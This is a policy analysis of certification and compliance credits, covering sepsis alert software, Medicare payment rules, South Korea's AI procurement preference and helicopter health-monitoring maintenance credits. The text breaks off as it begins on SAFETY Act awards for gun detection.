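Certifiers could also object that the Gujarat system needed a regulator to impose it. If one voluntary scheme assigned testers at random, a manufacturer could take its product to a more lenient scheme. This is a serious problem, and BBBOnLine's small membership suggests that strict voluntary schemes can struggle to attract applicants. Large buyers could solve this problem by agreeing to accept only the stricter scheme's certificates.

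### What carries over to monthly software

Random assignment and central payment should work just as well for software as for factories. A group of hospitals could pay into a fund that would randomly assign each sepsis alert tool to a laboratory for a year. The main obstacle is finding enough laboratories with the right skills, since even Singapore's accreditation programme began with only five firms.

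Repeat testing may work even better for software. A factory's emissions can change between two visits, so an honest auditor and an honest engineer may get different readings. A saved copy of version 4.2 stays the same, so a second laboratory that runs it on the same patient records with the same settings should get nearly the same result. A large difference would need an explanation.

Monthly releases also make a dishonest tester easier to catch, as long as each version gets its own test. Suppose a second laboratory repeats a random 20% of tests and always detects a false report. A tester who falsifies one annual report has an 80% chance of escaping detection, but one who falsifies 12 monthly reports has only about a 7% chance (0.8¹²). With monthly releases, the fund would pay for an average of 2.4 repeat tests per product each year.

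Paying laboratories for accuracy needs more care. If the fund rewards a laboratory for agreeing with the second laboratory, both could use records from the same unrepresentative patients and agree on the wrong answer. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a UK government blog post by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, warns that measurements can create such "perverse incentives". The second laboratory should therefore repeat some tests on records from other hospitals.

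Long-lasting certificates are poorly suited to predictive tools that are updated often. A ten-year certificate may be reasonable for a brick, but for a sepsis alert updated monthly it would cover 120 versions. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit notes that more detailed certificates generally have to expire sooner.

A scheme could also publish how many applicants it refuses and how many certificates it withdraws, so that buyers can see whether it is attracting weak products. For software released monthly, it should also publish failures by version. Otherwise a developer could fail in March, April and May, pass in June, and show hospitals only the June result.

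## What a certificate buys: kinds of compliance credit

A buyer may want a certified tool even if it is no more accurate than its competitors, because the certificate can bring a compliance credit. These credits fall into eight kinds, according to what the buyer gains.

| Credit | Example | Who grants it | Trigger | What the buyer must still do | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to buy or bid | European tender that asks for a label | Public buyer | The label or equivalent proof | Decide which requirements matter | Product certificate |
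| Payment | Medicare's hospital programme | Medicare's agency | Certified record software, and enough points for using it | Check that alerts inside the software work | Product certificate and use |
| Preference in a tender | South Korea's confirmation of AI products | Public institution | Confirmation that the product uses AI | Test safety and accuracy | Product status |
| Legal presumption or defence | Texas's AI law | Court | Following a recognised risk framework and finding the violation | Keep records that prove both | Good organisation |
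| Limited liability | US SAFETY Act | Department of Homeland Security | Approval of an anti-terrorism technology | Run the security system | Product approval |
| Cheaper insurance | AIUC-1 | Insurer | Tests and an audit | Meet the policy's conditions | Product and organisation |
| Fewer inspections | Helicopter gearbox monitor | Aviation authority | Approval for one stated use | Carry out all other maintenance | Product in that use |
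| Better regulatory score | Medicare's scoring of clinicians | Medicare's agency | Certified record software, and reports on its use | Report accurate data | Product certificate and use |

The EU's presumption of conformity also belongs in the fourth row. A trucking company's federal safety score is another score that could include a credit. The Medicare, Korean and Texas credits don't depend on how accurate a tool's predictions are.

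### How Medicare pays hospitals

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays most hospitals a set rate for each inpatient stay. The rate normally rises every October, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gives the full rise only to hospitals that report quality data and are "meaningful users" of certified record software.

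The full rise for the year from October 2026 is 2.3%, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). CMS started from a projected 3.2% rise in hospitals' costs and subtracted 0.9 percentage points for productivity. A hospital that isn't a meaningful user loses three-quarters of the increase, which the law calculates before the productivity deduction:

3.2 × 0.75 = 2.4 percentage points, and 2.3 − 2.4 = −0.1%.

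A hospital that received $100 million at last year's rate would therefore get $99.9 million for the same patients instead of $102.3 million. Medicare pays small "critical access" hospitals, most of them rural, based on their costs instead of a set rate. Their payment would drop from 101% to 100% of reasonable costs, so a hospital with $20 million in costs would lose $200,000.

CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Guide* (2026) explains what a hospital has to do to avoid the cut:

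1. It gets an identification number for its certified software from ONC's product list. For 2026, the number must start with "2026C".
2. It chooses a period of at least 180 days in a row during 2026 and reports how it used the software.
3. It attests that it reviewed its security risks, assessed itself against eight safety guides, and did not knowingly restrict the software's interoperability.
4. It scores at least 80 points, without a zero on any measure.
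5. It reports eight clinical quality measures for the whole year, five of them chosen by CMS.

| What earns points | Points available |
|---|---|
| Sending prescriptions electronically and checking a database of patients' past prescriptions | 20 |
| Exchanging records with other providers | 30 |
| Giving patients electronic access to their information | 25 |
| Sending data to public health agencies | 25 |
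| Optional reporting to other registries | 5 (bonus) |

A hospital could score all 105 points with its sepsis alert switched off. The safety guides do little to change this, because the hospital only has to confirm that it did the self-assessment, whatever the result.

Results for 2026 affect most hospitals' payments from October 2027. CMS hasn't yet set the payment increase for that period. If a hospital's software loses its certification in the meantime, the hospital can apply for a hardship exception. Even if the developer caused the loss, the hospital has to show that it tried in good faith to get another certified system. Each exception lasts one year, and a hospital can have no more than five in total.

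CMS ties more money to certified software than to some measures of patient safety. A hospital that isn't a meaningful user of certified record software loses three quarters of its annual increase, while one that fails to report quality data loses a quarter. Hospitals in the worst quarter for infections and other conditions that patients acquire during their stay lose 1% of their Medicare payments. That penalty and the one for not being a meaningful user apply to slightly different payments, but a hospital could lose more than twice as much for lacking certified record software as for being among the worst at preventing these conditions.

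In the July 2026 rule, CMS also cut the list of certification criteria its programme requires, in line with the cuts ONC had proposed. ONC later decided to keep most of the criteria it had planned to remove, so its programme may include some that Medicare no longer requires. CMS stopped asking hospitals to attest about ONC's reviews of certified software and certifiers' surveillance of it. These are the follow-up checks most likely to reveal a fault after installation.

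### How Medicare pays clinicians

Doctors and other clinicians get a score from 0 to 100 under the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS). A score below 75 for 2026 reduces their Medicare payments in 2028, a score of exactly 75 leaves them unchanged, and a higher score can increase them, according to CMS's *2026 Promoting Interoperability Quick Start Guide*. The largest reduction is 9%, according to the software vendor ModMed's *2026 MIPS Updates*. For a clinician with $200,000 in affected payments, that would be $18,000. CMS's *2026 Quality Payment Program Final Rule Fact Sheet and Policy Comparison Table* (2025) keeps the threshold at 75 through the 2028 performance year.

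The interoperability category normally counts for 25 of the 100 points, and clinicians need certified software to earn them. Without that software, a clinician with perfect scores in every other category would get 75 points, which avoids a penalty but doesn't earn a bonus. Any lower score in those categories would mean a penalty. Some clinicians, including those in small practices, can have the interoperability points moved to other categories.

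Clinicians can leave MIPS if they participate enough in an "advanced alternative payment model", in which groups of providers accept some financial risk. But such a model must require certified record software, as the accountable care association NAACOS notes in *Promoting Interoperability for MSSP ACOs* (2026).

CMS is withdrawing a different payment credit. Medicare pays hospitals extra for some new technologies, and devices that the FDA had designated as "breakthroughs" could qualify without showing that they substantially improved patients' care. CMS will end this route starting with the 2028 applications, so makers will need clinical evidence to qualify. The American College of Cardiology (ACC) objected to the change. In the latest round, CMS approved seven of 11 heart-related applications through that route and denied one, while applicants withdrew the other three, according to ACC's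 *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026). CMS hasn't introduced a similar evidence requirement for record software.

### South Korea's preference for AI products

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and gives public buyers two reasons to prefer an assessed AI product. The first concerns "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The category includes AI used in health services, medical devices and transport, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

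When the South Korean government buys high-impact AI, it must give priority to products that have been assessed for their effects on fundamental rights. The law firm Shin & Kim also describes a preference for certified systems. A public hospital would therefore favour a sepsis alert whose developer had checked, for example, whether it treats some groups of patients unfairly. The developer could do this carefully without measuring how many septic patients the alert misses overall. The draft rules of September 2025 would also let developers carry out the assessment themselves, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) by the Washington think tank ITIF.

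The second preference applies to AI in general. An amendment to the Act requires public institutions to consider AI products first when they buy goods or services. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports that the government approved the detailed rules on 14 July 2026, a week before the amendment was due to take effect. The draft rules covered products that an industry association had confirmed as using AI and any others that the science ministry listed, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

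The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *AI 공공조달 문턱 낮아졌지만…"납품 후 책임까지 따져야*, describes a confirmation process that takes up to 45 days. The industry association takes the application, and a telecommunications technology association carries out the technical review. Suppliers of confirmed products get an extra 1.5 technical points in some qualification reviews, which would be enough for a bidder one point short of the pass mark to pass. The government has also relaxed some requirements for previous sales, and its multiple-supplier contracts now require only two competing companies in a product's category, instead of three.

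A supplier with only the confirmation can show that its product is AI and that it worked in a demonstration. Confirmation does not certify quality or security, and Bang Seok-ho, who heads a law firm's AI centre, told a seminar in September that it doesn't guarantee safety or reliability. *포티투마루, 정부 공인 AI 제품·서비스로 공공 진출 탄력* (이, 2026) reports that when the company 42Maru got two products confirmed that month, reviewers had checked that the AI ran, produced results and worked with connected systems. 42Maru also had separate certificates for trustworthiness.

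This preference could lead a safety buyer to choose a worse tool. Suppose a hospital compares a machine-learning sepsis alert with a simple rule based on fever and heart rate, and the simple rule catches more cases on its wards. The hospital still has to consider AI first, and the weaker product may get the bonus points. The law doesn't require the hospital to buy the AI product, so it can choose the simple rule if its own test results justify the decision.

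The amendment also protects purchasing officials. Digital Today reported that if an AI product causes losses to their institution, they have to compensate the institution only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This should make officials less afraid to try new tools, but it also gives them less reason to check a supplier's figures carefully.

### State laws that reward good organisation

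Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits certain uses of AI, such as intentionally encouraging people to harm themselves or intentionally and unlawfully discriminating against them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation the company can't correct.

A company has a defence under the Act if it discovers the violation in one of several ways, including its own testing or an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's AI risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. The Act doesn't require a certificate. A company could offer its ISO/IEC 42001 certification as evidence that it follows a recognised framework, but it would still need to show that its review found the violation.

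This defence is worth little to a hospital with a weak sepsis alert. Missing septic patients by mistake isn't one of the prohibited uses, so the hospital probably wouldn't need a defence under the Act. The defence also wouldn't apply if a patient's family sued for negligence, because it covers only cases the attorney general brings under the Act. The hospital could still use its risk-management records to argue that it took reasonable care, as it could without the Act.

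Colorado's 2024 AI law, which dealt with discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and health care, included a broader defence. A company that found and corrected a violation could use this defence if it followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Legislators later postponed the law, so companies should check the current text before relying on it. Both states based the defence on how a company manages its risks, not on a tool's error rate.

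### Insurance based on a certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers' questions. The standard combines tests of the agent with checks on how the company controls it, and the start-up offers insurance to companies that pass. The credit therefore depends on both the product and the organisation. Insured companies must still follow the conditions of their policies, which may include reporting incidents and significant changes to the agent.

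Insurers lose money if a certified agent makes expensive mistakes, so they have a better reason to care about accuracy than the certifiers in most schemes, who collect their fees whatever happens to the buyer. This incentive is weaker if the organisation that sets the standard earns fees while a separate insurer pays the claims. AI insurance is too new to have a long claims history, so a lower premium today reflects an insurer's judgement about risk more than experience of losses.

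AIUC-1 isn't well suited to most predictive safety tools. A sepsis score doesn't carry out tasks the way an agent does, and the developer's insurance might not cover a hospital that relied on the score. A hospital that wants insurance coverage needs to check who the policy covers and whether it pays for injuries caused by missed cases.

### When a public buyer asks for a label

Under Article 43 of the 2014 procurement directive, public buyers in the European Union can require a specific label if its requirements are objective, relevant to the contract, open to all suppliers and set by an independent party. They must also accept any other label that confirms equivalent requirements, so they can't always reject a product that lacks the label they named.

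The buyer has to accept other proof, such as the manufacturer's technical file, when a supplier clearly could not have obtained the label or an equivalent in time through no fault of its own. The supplier then has to prove that its product meets the same requirements. A company that decided not to pay for certification can't rely on this exception. Article 44 sets similar rules for test reports and certificates from particular laboratories or certifiers.

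Suppose a public hospital in Ireland wants a sepsis alert with a label that requires 85% sensitivity on patients from other hospitals. A French developer with a different label could still bid if that label required at least the same sensitivity on comparable patients. A developer whose label certified only good management would not have shown that its alert was this sensitive. The hospital could judge either bid only if it knew what its preferred label required.

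The Dutch province of North Holland asked for coffee machines and supplies with the EKO organic label and the Max Havelaar fair-trade label, but did not list the criteria behind the labels or allow other proof. Partly for those reasons, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Netherlands in 2012 under an earlier directive. The current directive gives buyers more freedom to ask for a specific label, but they must still accept equivalents.

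The rule makes certificate-only tenders harder to run. This is useful for predictive tools because buyers must consider the requirements behind the certificate, but hospital staff without much statistical training may have to compare two labels that define sepsis differently. Private hospitals generally aren't subject to these rules and can insist on any certificate.

The European Commission planned to propose a replacement for the 2014 procurement directives in 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, and it would need time to take effect, so the 2014 directives still govern current tenders.

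### The argument for giving credit

People who want to reward buyers for choosing certified predictive tools usually assume that the tools prevent harm. This argument needs four premises:

1. The certificate covers the version in use.
2. The tests predict how the tool will perform at the buyer's site.
3. Staff act on the output.
4. Acting on it reduces harm.

The benefit can shrink at every step, as in this invented example of a hospital with 100 septic patients a year.

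| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| Septic patients | 100 |
| The certified version would flag, at the sensitivity in the test | 80 |
| The installed version flags at this hospital | 60 |
| Staff treat sooner because of the alert | 30 |
| Survive because of the earlier treatment | 2 |

Saving two lives a year could easily justify buying the alert. But a regulator who based the credit on the 80 patients in the certifier's test would greatly overestimate what the hospital achieved.

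Software changes after the sale, which weakens the first premise. The Korean confirmations for 42Maru list versions 1.1 and 1.3 of its two products, and buyers will presumably install later ones. Bang argues that one inspection at delivery can't be enough for AI, and that contracts should settle who pays for updates and who is responsible if an update creates a security hole. A scheme could address this by requiring a change plan like the FDA's and ending the credit when the installed version falls outside the plan.

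Even when the version is right, the second premise can fail because of local differences. The newer Epic sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different health systems. ITIF similarly criticizes South Korea's law for checking whether companies follow procedures rather than how their systems perform in the real world, and recommends that the country's AI safety institute test systems after deployment. For a sepsis alert, a regulator could withhold the credit until the hospital had measured sensitivity on its own patients, though small hospitals would need to pool their cases.

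A credit for buying a tool does not make staff respond to it, which undermines the third premise. Nurses may ignore an alert that is usually wrong, or see it only after a doctor has started treatment. A regulator can reward use as well as purchase. Medicare's programme, for example, awards hospitals some of their points according to the share of prescriptions they send electronically. A similar measure for sepsis could count how often staff examined a flagged patient within 30 minutes. Hospitals might then tell nurses to click "examined" without seeing the patient, so the regulator would have to compare the clicks with later tests and treatment.

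The fourth premise is the hardest to establish because an alert can also cause harm. If only one alert in seven is correct, staff may give unnecessary antibiotics to some of the other six patients or neglect someone who needs their attention more. The Thai trial of a sepsis alert didn't establish that earlier antibiotics helped patients recover. Somebody has to compare what happens to patients with and without the alert, because a certifier can't resolve this by testing the software more carefully.

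Regulators could avoid relying on any of the four premises by paying for outcomes. From the 2030 payment year, after two years of confidential reports to hospitals, CMS will base payment cuts partly on how many sepsis patients return to hospital within 30 days. A hospital that does better under this measure benefits whether it used a certified alert, an uncertified one or more nurses. The measure adjusts for differences in patients' risk, but if an alert leads doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the hospital's return rate may still fall even though no patient is better off.

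### Paying for adoption

A credit can also be justified as a reward for adoption, even without evidence that each certified product reduces harm. CMS describes its hospital programme as encouraging hospitals to "adopt, implement, upgrade" and use certified record software. The argument is strong for record exchange because each hospital that joins makes the system more useful to the others. A hospital can send a patient's records electronically only if the other hospital can receive them. For record exchange, the certificate mainly needs to show that systems are compatible.

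South Korea also intends its preference for confirmed AI products to create demand. Public buyers can be new companies' first customers and give them a chance to improve their products in real use. The government can make this case without proving that every confirmed product is safe, but it needs to stop buyers from treating confirmation as proof of safety.

The adoption argument is weaker for a sepsis alert. A hospital gets little benefit from another hospital's alert unless it learns from the results. Rewarding adoption too early can also spread a tool as weak as the first Epic model proved to be at Michigan. A temporary credit for hospitals that publish their alert's sensitivity, false alerts and effect on treatment would be a better use of the money, because other hospitals could learn from the results even if the alert turned out to be useless.

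Adoption credits should also end or change once most buyers have adopted the product. Almost all US hospitals already have certified record systems, so the Medicare penalty can persuade few more to buy one. It still discourages hospitals from giving up their certified systems and encourages them to exchange data. CMS could keep the penalty for those reasons but reallocate some of the 80 points a hospital needs, so that hospitals earn them by showing that their safety alerts work on their own patients.

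## Maintenance credit in aviation: approval for one stated use

Mechanics inspect, overhaul or replace many helicopter parts after a fixed number of flight hours. An aviation authority can let an operator delay or drop one of these tasks if a monitoring system makes it unnecessary, and engineers call this permission a maintenance credit. Unlike Medicare's credit for certified record software, a maintenance credit depends on how well the system predicts harm, because the applicant has to prove that the system can do the particular task it replaces.

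### From a worn gear to a mechanic

Helicopters need monitoring more than aeroplanes do because many of their parts have no backup. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes in its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2024/009/R* (2024) that the rotors and the system that drives them can contain more than a hundred critical parts. The failure of any one could be catastrophic. Older inspection methods gave no reliable early warning of some failures, including fatigue cracks.

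A health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) does two jobs. Usage monitoring records how crews fly the helicopter, which affects how quickly its parts wear out. Health monitoring looks for damage, mainly through vibration:

1. Sensors on the gearbox measure vibration. An on-board computer records it in steady flight, because manoeuvres also change the vibration.
2. Staff transfer the recordings to a computer on the ground.
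3. Software isolates the vibration of one gear, for example by averaging many turns so that noise from other parts cancels out. It then calculates a number, called an indicator, that rises as a particular kind of damage gets worse.
4. The system raises an alert if the indicator passes a threshold.
5. An engineer investigates and decides whether a mechanic needs to repair or replace anything.

### With and without credit

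According to Walz (2012) in *PHM Standards Panel 2012*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines credit as approval for a monitoring application that "adds to, replaces, or intervenes in" accepted maintenance practices or flight operations.

Rajamani gives an example in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*. Mechanics check an engine's chip detectors, magnetic plugs that collect metal flakes from the oil, every 100 flight hours. The manufacturer then adds a sensor that continuously measures debris in the oil, and the interval rises to 500 hours, which eliminates four out of five inspections. If the engine had included the sensor from the start, there would be no earlier interval to compare, and Rajamani would call the benefit an airworthiness credit.

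Most monitoring began without maintenance credit. Aerossurance's *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit* explains that operators in the UK and Norway introduced HUMS as an extra safety measure for offshore flights. Authorities approved it on a "no hazard, no credit" basis, meaning the equipment wouldn't endanger the helicopter, but nobody could skip maintenance because of it. EASA now distinguishes three purposes.

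| Purpose of the monitor | Existing inspections | What EASA assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information | All continue | The installation |
| Meeting a rule for riskier flights, such as offshore ones | All continue | A reasoned case that it will detect faults, then its record in service |
| Credit | Some may change or stop | Tests or service data involving real damage, then usually its record in service |

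The manual for a monitor in the first row must state that the monitor provides no safety benefit. GPMS International, which makes such systems, complained that this "promotes a falsity", according to EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-03* (2024). GPMS has a point, since an extra warning can lead a mechanic to a cracked gear. It would be better for the manual to state that nobody has assessed the benefit and that every inspection must continue.

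### Replacing a gearbox inspection

EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024) sets out how an applicant can get credit for a vibration monitor. EASA no longer accepts an FAA text, MG 15, for this purpose. In an invented example, mechanics open a gearbox every 100 flight hours to check a bearing for flaking metal, and the manufacturer wants to replace this inspection with a vibration threshold.

The manufacturer first defines the credit by specifying the bearing, the type of damage, the failure that could follow and the inspection it wants to drop. Approval wouldn't allow an operator to stop inspecting the gear next to the bearing, even if the same sensor picks up the gear's vibration.

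Next, the manufacturer assesses what would happen if the monitor missed the damage. If the bearing could break up and stop the rotor, the failure is catastrophic. With no other protection, EASA's target is then no more than one monitor failure that hides the damage per billion flight hours. If mechanics continue an independent check, such as examining a chip detector that would reveal the flaking in time, the target eases to one per ten million hours.

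The equipment then has to meet that target. The airborne part goes through the same process as other equipment on the helicopter. The ground part is more difficult because it usually runs on ordinary commercial computers. EASA expects the manufacturer to test the ground software extensively, protect the data files from corruption and give operators a way to check the software on their own machines. For a failure this serious, the data can't be processed by an ordinary computer alone, so the manufacturer also has to provide an independent check of the results.

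To validate the algorithm, the manufacturer must find out how quickly the damage grows. Suppose it runs five damaged bearings and measures the time from when vibration clearly reveals the damage to when the bearing becomes unsafe. The shortest time is 180 hours. Five bearings is a small sample, so the manufacturer divides by three and claims only 60 hours. EASA's standard target is at least three data reviews within that time, so operators must review the data at least every 20 hours.

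The manufacturer also has to choose the threshold. Suppose the indicator for healthy bearings averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. For bearings whose damage has just become detectable, the worst-case average is 8, with a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a normal distribution:

| Threshold | Chance that one reading misses a damaged bearing | Chance that one reading flags a healthy bearing |
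|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 160 |
| 5 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 3.5 million |

With one reading per flight hour, a threshold of 4 would produce about one false alert every 160 hours. EASA suggests that monitors should cause unnecessary maintenance less than once per 1,000 flight hours across a fleet, so a threshold of 5 is the best of the three.

Finally, the manufacturer writes the continuing instructions. These cover how often to review the data, what to do after an alert, how to calibrate the system and what to do when a bearing moves to another helicopter. They also have to cover what to do if the monitor breaks. In this example, mechanics would go back to opening the gearbox every 100 hours until someone repaired the monitor.

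### Why the whole chain counts

The damaged bearing in the example would give about 60 readings before it became unsafe. One missed reading hardly matters if the errors are independent, but a loose sensor, a failed download or an engineer who closes the alert without reading it could make all 60 useless. A good algorithm can't compensate for any of these, just as an accurate sepsis model can't compensate for a lactate result with no unit.

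Authorities therefore assess the chain "end to end". In Walz's account, the chain starts where the aircraft collects the data and ends with a result that is meaningful for the credit without significant further processing. EASA counts the operating instructions as part of the monitoring system. Under one of its suggested targets, the system fails to collect a full set of data within the required interval less than once per 1,000 fleet flight hours.

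The time between a recording and a decision matters too. After a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter accident at a North Sea platform in December 2016, investigators recommended requiring near-real-time analysis of vibration data, so that crews would know about any exceeded threshold at least before take-off and after landing. EASA says its 2024 guidance addresses the recommendation, but the guidance leaves such warnings optional. EASA is also sceptical of vibration alerts that tell a pilot to land immediately, because a false alert could endanger the helicopter.

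### Evidence when real faults are rare

Critical bearings fail so rarely that a manufacturer could wait decades for enough natural cases. EASA accepts both direct and indirect evidence. Direct evidence comes from helicopters in service, trials on a helicopter, and tests in which damage develops naturally or engineers create it. Indirect evidence includes computer models of the vibration and the technique's record in other applications. A monitor that only helps meet an offshore rule can rely on indirect evidence, but a maintenance credit needs direct evidence as well.

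EASA suggests how many direct cases an applicant should plan for if it has no established method of its own.

| If the monitor misses the fault, the result is | Least favourable case | Most favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 7 | 4 |
| Hazardous | 5 | 3 |
| Major | 4 | 2 |

The number of cases required falls if the vibration is easy to interpret, the monitor has a larger safety margin or an independent check remains in place. In the example, keeping the chip detector reduces it from seven to five. The applicant needs that many cases to study how the damage grows and, in principle, the same number again to study how well the monitor detects it. A single test often can't do both, because running a bearing under harsh conditions to see how fast it fails can also change its vibration.

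Under EASA's approach, engineers use each of the seven tests to measure how fast the damage grows and how far the indicator rises, and then add safety margins. Seven cases would be far too few to estimate sensitivity by counting hits and misses. Even if the monitor caught all seven, a tester could be 95% confident only that it catches at least 65% of such faults. The engineers' method is reasonable when they understand why a flaking bearing vibrates. It would be much harder to justify for a sepsis alert, because patients vary more than bearings and researchers can't give them sepsis to test the alert.

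The same standard applies to machine learning. An applicant can use it to combine several indicators into one alert, but has to validate that alert like any other. Without that validation, the alert is only a supplementary feature and can't support a credit.

After approval, the manufacturer normally checks its assumptions during a "controlled service introduction". EASA recommends at least eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flight hours. This is enough to reveal failed downloads and frequent false alerts, but probably not missed faults. If a type of damage starts once per 100,000 flight hours, the chance of seeing even one case in 5,000 hours is only about 5%. Operators can usually start using the credit before this period ends, so the evidence from before approval has to be strong enough by itself.

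### The operator needs approval too

Under FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), a US airline or charter company that buys a monitor can get maintenance credit only if the aircraft's monitoring system has design approval and the company has a separate authorisation for its own programme. The operator has to list what it will monitor, train its staff and explain how it will use the data. If data are missing, mechanics may have to do the original task. An operator that uses the monitor only for extra tasks that don't affect airworthiness doesn't need this authorisation.

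The standards organisation SAE International offers applicants a checklist in ARP5987A, *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2024). It covers the whole chain for engine monitoring, on board and on the ground, but explicitly leaves the question "how much mitigation and evidence are enough?" to the applicant and the regulator. The newer ARP7122 extends the approach to the whole aircraft. Rajamani, who worked on both documents, describes it as a roadmap that doesn't prescribe details. EASA's numbers for helicopters are more useful to a company estimating the cost of an application.

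*Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) says that large aeroplanes have no equivalent of EASA's helicopter guidance. It gives this as one reason airlines have been slow to replace inspections with monitoring. Airlines mostly monitor non-critical systems or use monitoring to add tasks. Rajamani is more optimistic, because the industry's method for planning airline maintenance now includes a step for deciding whether monitoring can replace a scheduled task. He still expects difficulties with commercial ground equipment and with justifying the investment.

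### Few credits, and little evidence of results

No authority appears to publish a count of the credits it has granted. In *Unsettled Issues Concerning Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems and Maintenance Credits*, Rajamani (2020) refers to "a few limited successes" and reports that ARP7122 describes five examples in detail. The best-documented helicopter cases involve Sikorsky's S-92.

| FAA approval | Part | Limit before | Limit with credit |
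|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Main rotor hub | 4,900 hours | One extension, calculated for each hub |
| 2023 | Main rotor hub | 9,000 hours | 15,000 hours or 45,000 flight cycles |
| 2024 | Certain main gearbox housings | 4,300 hours | Up to 1,200 hours or 3,600 flight cycles more |

Helicopters Magazine's *Sikorsky gets approval to extend S-92 main rotor hub* gives the 2012 limit. The later figures come from Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Receives FAA Certification for Life Extension of S-92A Main Gear Box* (2024), except the size of the gearbox extension, which comes from AIN (2024).

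All three are usage credits. Sikorsky used records of how operators had flown to show that parts could safely last longer than their standard limits. None of the three replaced an inspection with a vibration threshold, which is harder because the monitor has to detect damage. Usage credits can be large because manufacturers set standard limits for demanding flying. Aerossurance reports that in early Airbus Helicopters studies, some limits were a half or a third of what the parts could safely reach on realistic missions. The same records could justify a shorter limit for a part on a helicopter that flies unusually hard.

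Operators sometimes get similar relief without a monitoring credit. In November 2024, Sikorsky raised two S-92 inspection intervals, from 375 to 500 hours and from 750 to 1,000. It based the change on 20 years of maintenance records, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Increases S-92® Inspection Intervals* (2024), and expects the longer intervals to save up to 30 inspections over a helicopter's 30,000-hour life.

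We don't know whether credits have made helicopters safer. Lockheed Martin, which owns Sikorsky, says its method improves safety, but its announcements give no failure rates before and after the extensions. EASA says it can't develop measures to evaluate its 2024 guidance because compliance is voluntary. EASA could at least publish how many credits it grants and how many faults the approved monitors catch and miss, since applicants already have to report to it during the service introduction.

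### Is the burden too heavy?

Manufacturers warned EASA that demanding too much proof could make flying less safe. GPMS argued that higher certification costs would discourage operators from installing monitors, and that Sikorsky had spent millions on past credits for minimal extensions to overhaul intervals. Airbus Helicopters calculated that one case in EASA's draft amounted to a combined failure rate of one per 100 trillion flight hours, whereas the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion. It predicted that some helicopters would need two or three copies of the monitor, and that manufacturers wouldn't build such systems.

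Dropping an inspection is riskier than adding a warning. Suppose an inspection finds 90% of developing faults, a monitor finds 80%, and the two miss faults independently. Adding the monitor to the inspection cuts the share of missed faults from 10% to 2%, while replacing the inspection with the monitor raises it to 20%.

| Protection | Faults missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Inspection alone | 100 |
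| Inspection and monitor | 20 |
| Monitor alone | 200 |

Adding the same monitor to the inspection prevents four-fifths of the misses, but replacing the inspection with it doubles them. An authority should therefore approve it as an addition but refuse it as a replacement until someone shows that it is at least as good as the inspection.

That comparison should include the harm inspections cause. Mechanics can damage a healthy gearbox or reassemble it wrongly, so a monitor that finds slightly fewer faults could still be safer overall. The manufacturer would need figures for maintenance errors to make this case.

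Airbus's objection to the numbers was sound, and EASA responded to comments on its draft by introducing graduated targets. In one case, the final text allows damage to start once per 100,000 flight hours and the monitor to fail once per ten million. Multiplying the two, as Airbus did, gives one in a trillion, still a thousand times stricter than the usual limit. But the multiplication understates the risk if a broken monitor can go unnoticed for many flights.

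GPMS's objection is strongest for monitors that operators install to meet an offshore rule. All the inspections continue, so a weak monitor does little harm as long as mechanics don't become less careful. EASA replied that it had changed only its guidance and added no requirements. This is formally correct, but EASA also says it expects applicants to follow the main points of the guidance, including the service introduction. It doesn't expect them to run tests with damaged parts, and operators can use the monitor during the service introduction. GPMS gave no estimate of the extra cost per helicopter, so it is hard to judge how many small operators would choose not to buy a monitor.

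## Liability protection and purchasing rules for gun detection

Several US states have offered schools money for gun detection software only if it held an award under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 federal law that limits lawsuits after terrorist attacks. This condition is valuable to companies that hold the award, but schools can't learn from the award how many guns the software finds. The proof required is much weaker than for helicopter maintenance credit, which an operator gets only after someone proves that a monitor can do one particular task.

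The software analyses video from a school's existing cameras and raises an alert when it recognises a visible gun. At ZeroEyes, the company that has gained most from these rules, former police officers and military veterans review each alert before passing it to the school and the police.

### What the SAFETY Act limits

Congress wanted to stop the fear of lawsuits from keeping useful security products off the market. Suppose a company sells a scanner for $50,000, and an attacker gets past it and kills 30 people. The families could sue for more than the company is worth, so a cautious company might never offer the scanner.

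The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can give a product one of three levels of award. The first row of the table uses the wording of a one-page DHS summary, and the second follows a rule of thumb in the DHS *FAQs*.

| | Developmental Testing and Evaluation (DT&E) Designation | Designation | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it works | "Needs more proof, but potential exists" | Proven, with confidence that the result is repeatable | Consistently proven, with high confidence that it will last |
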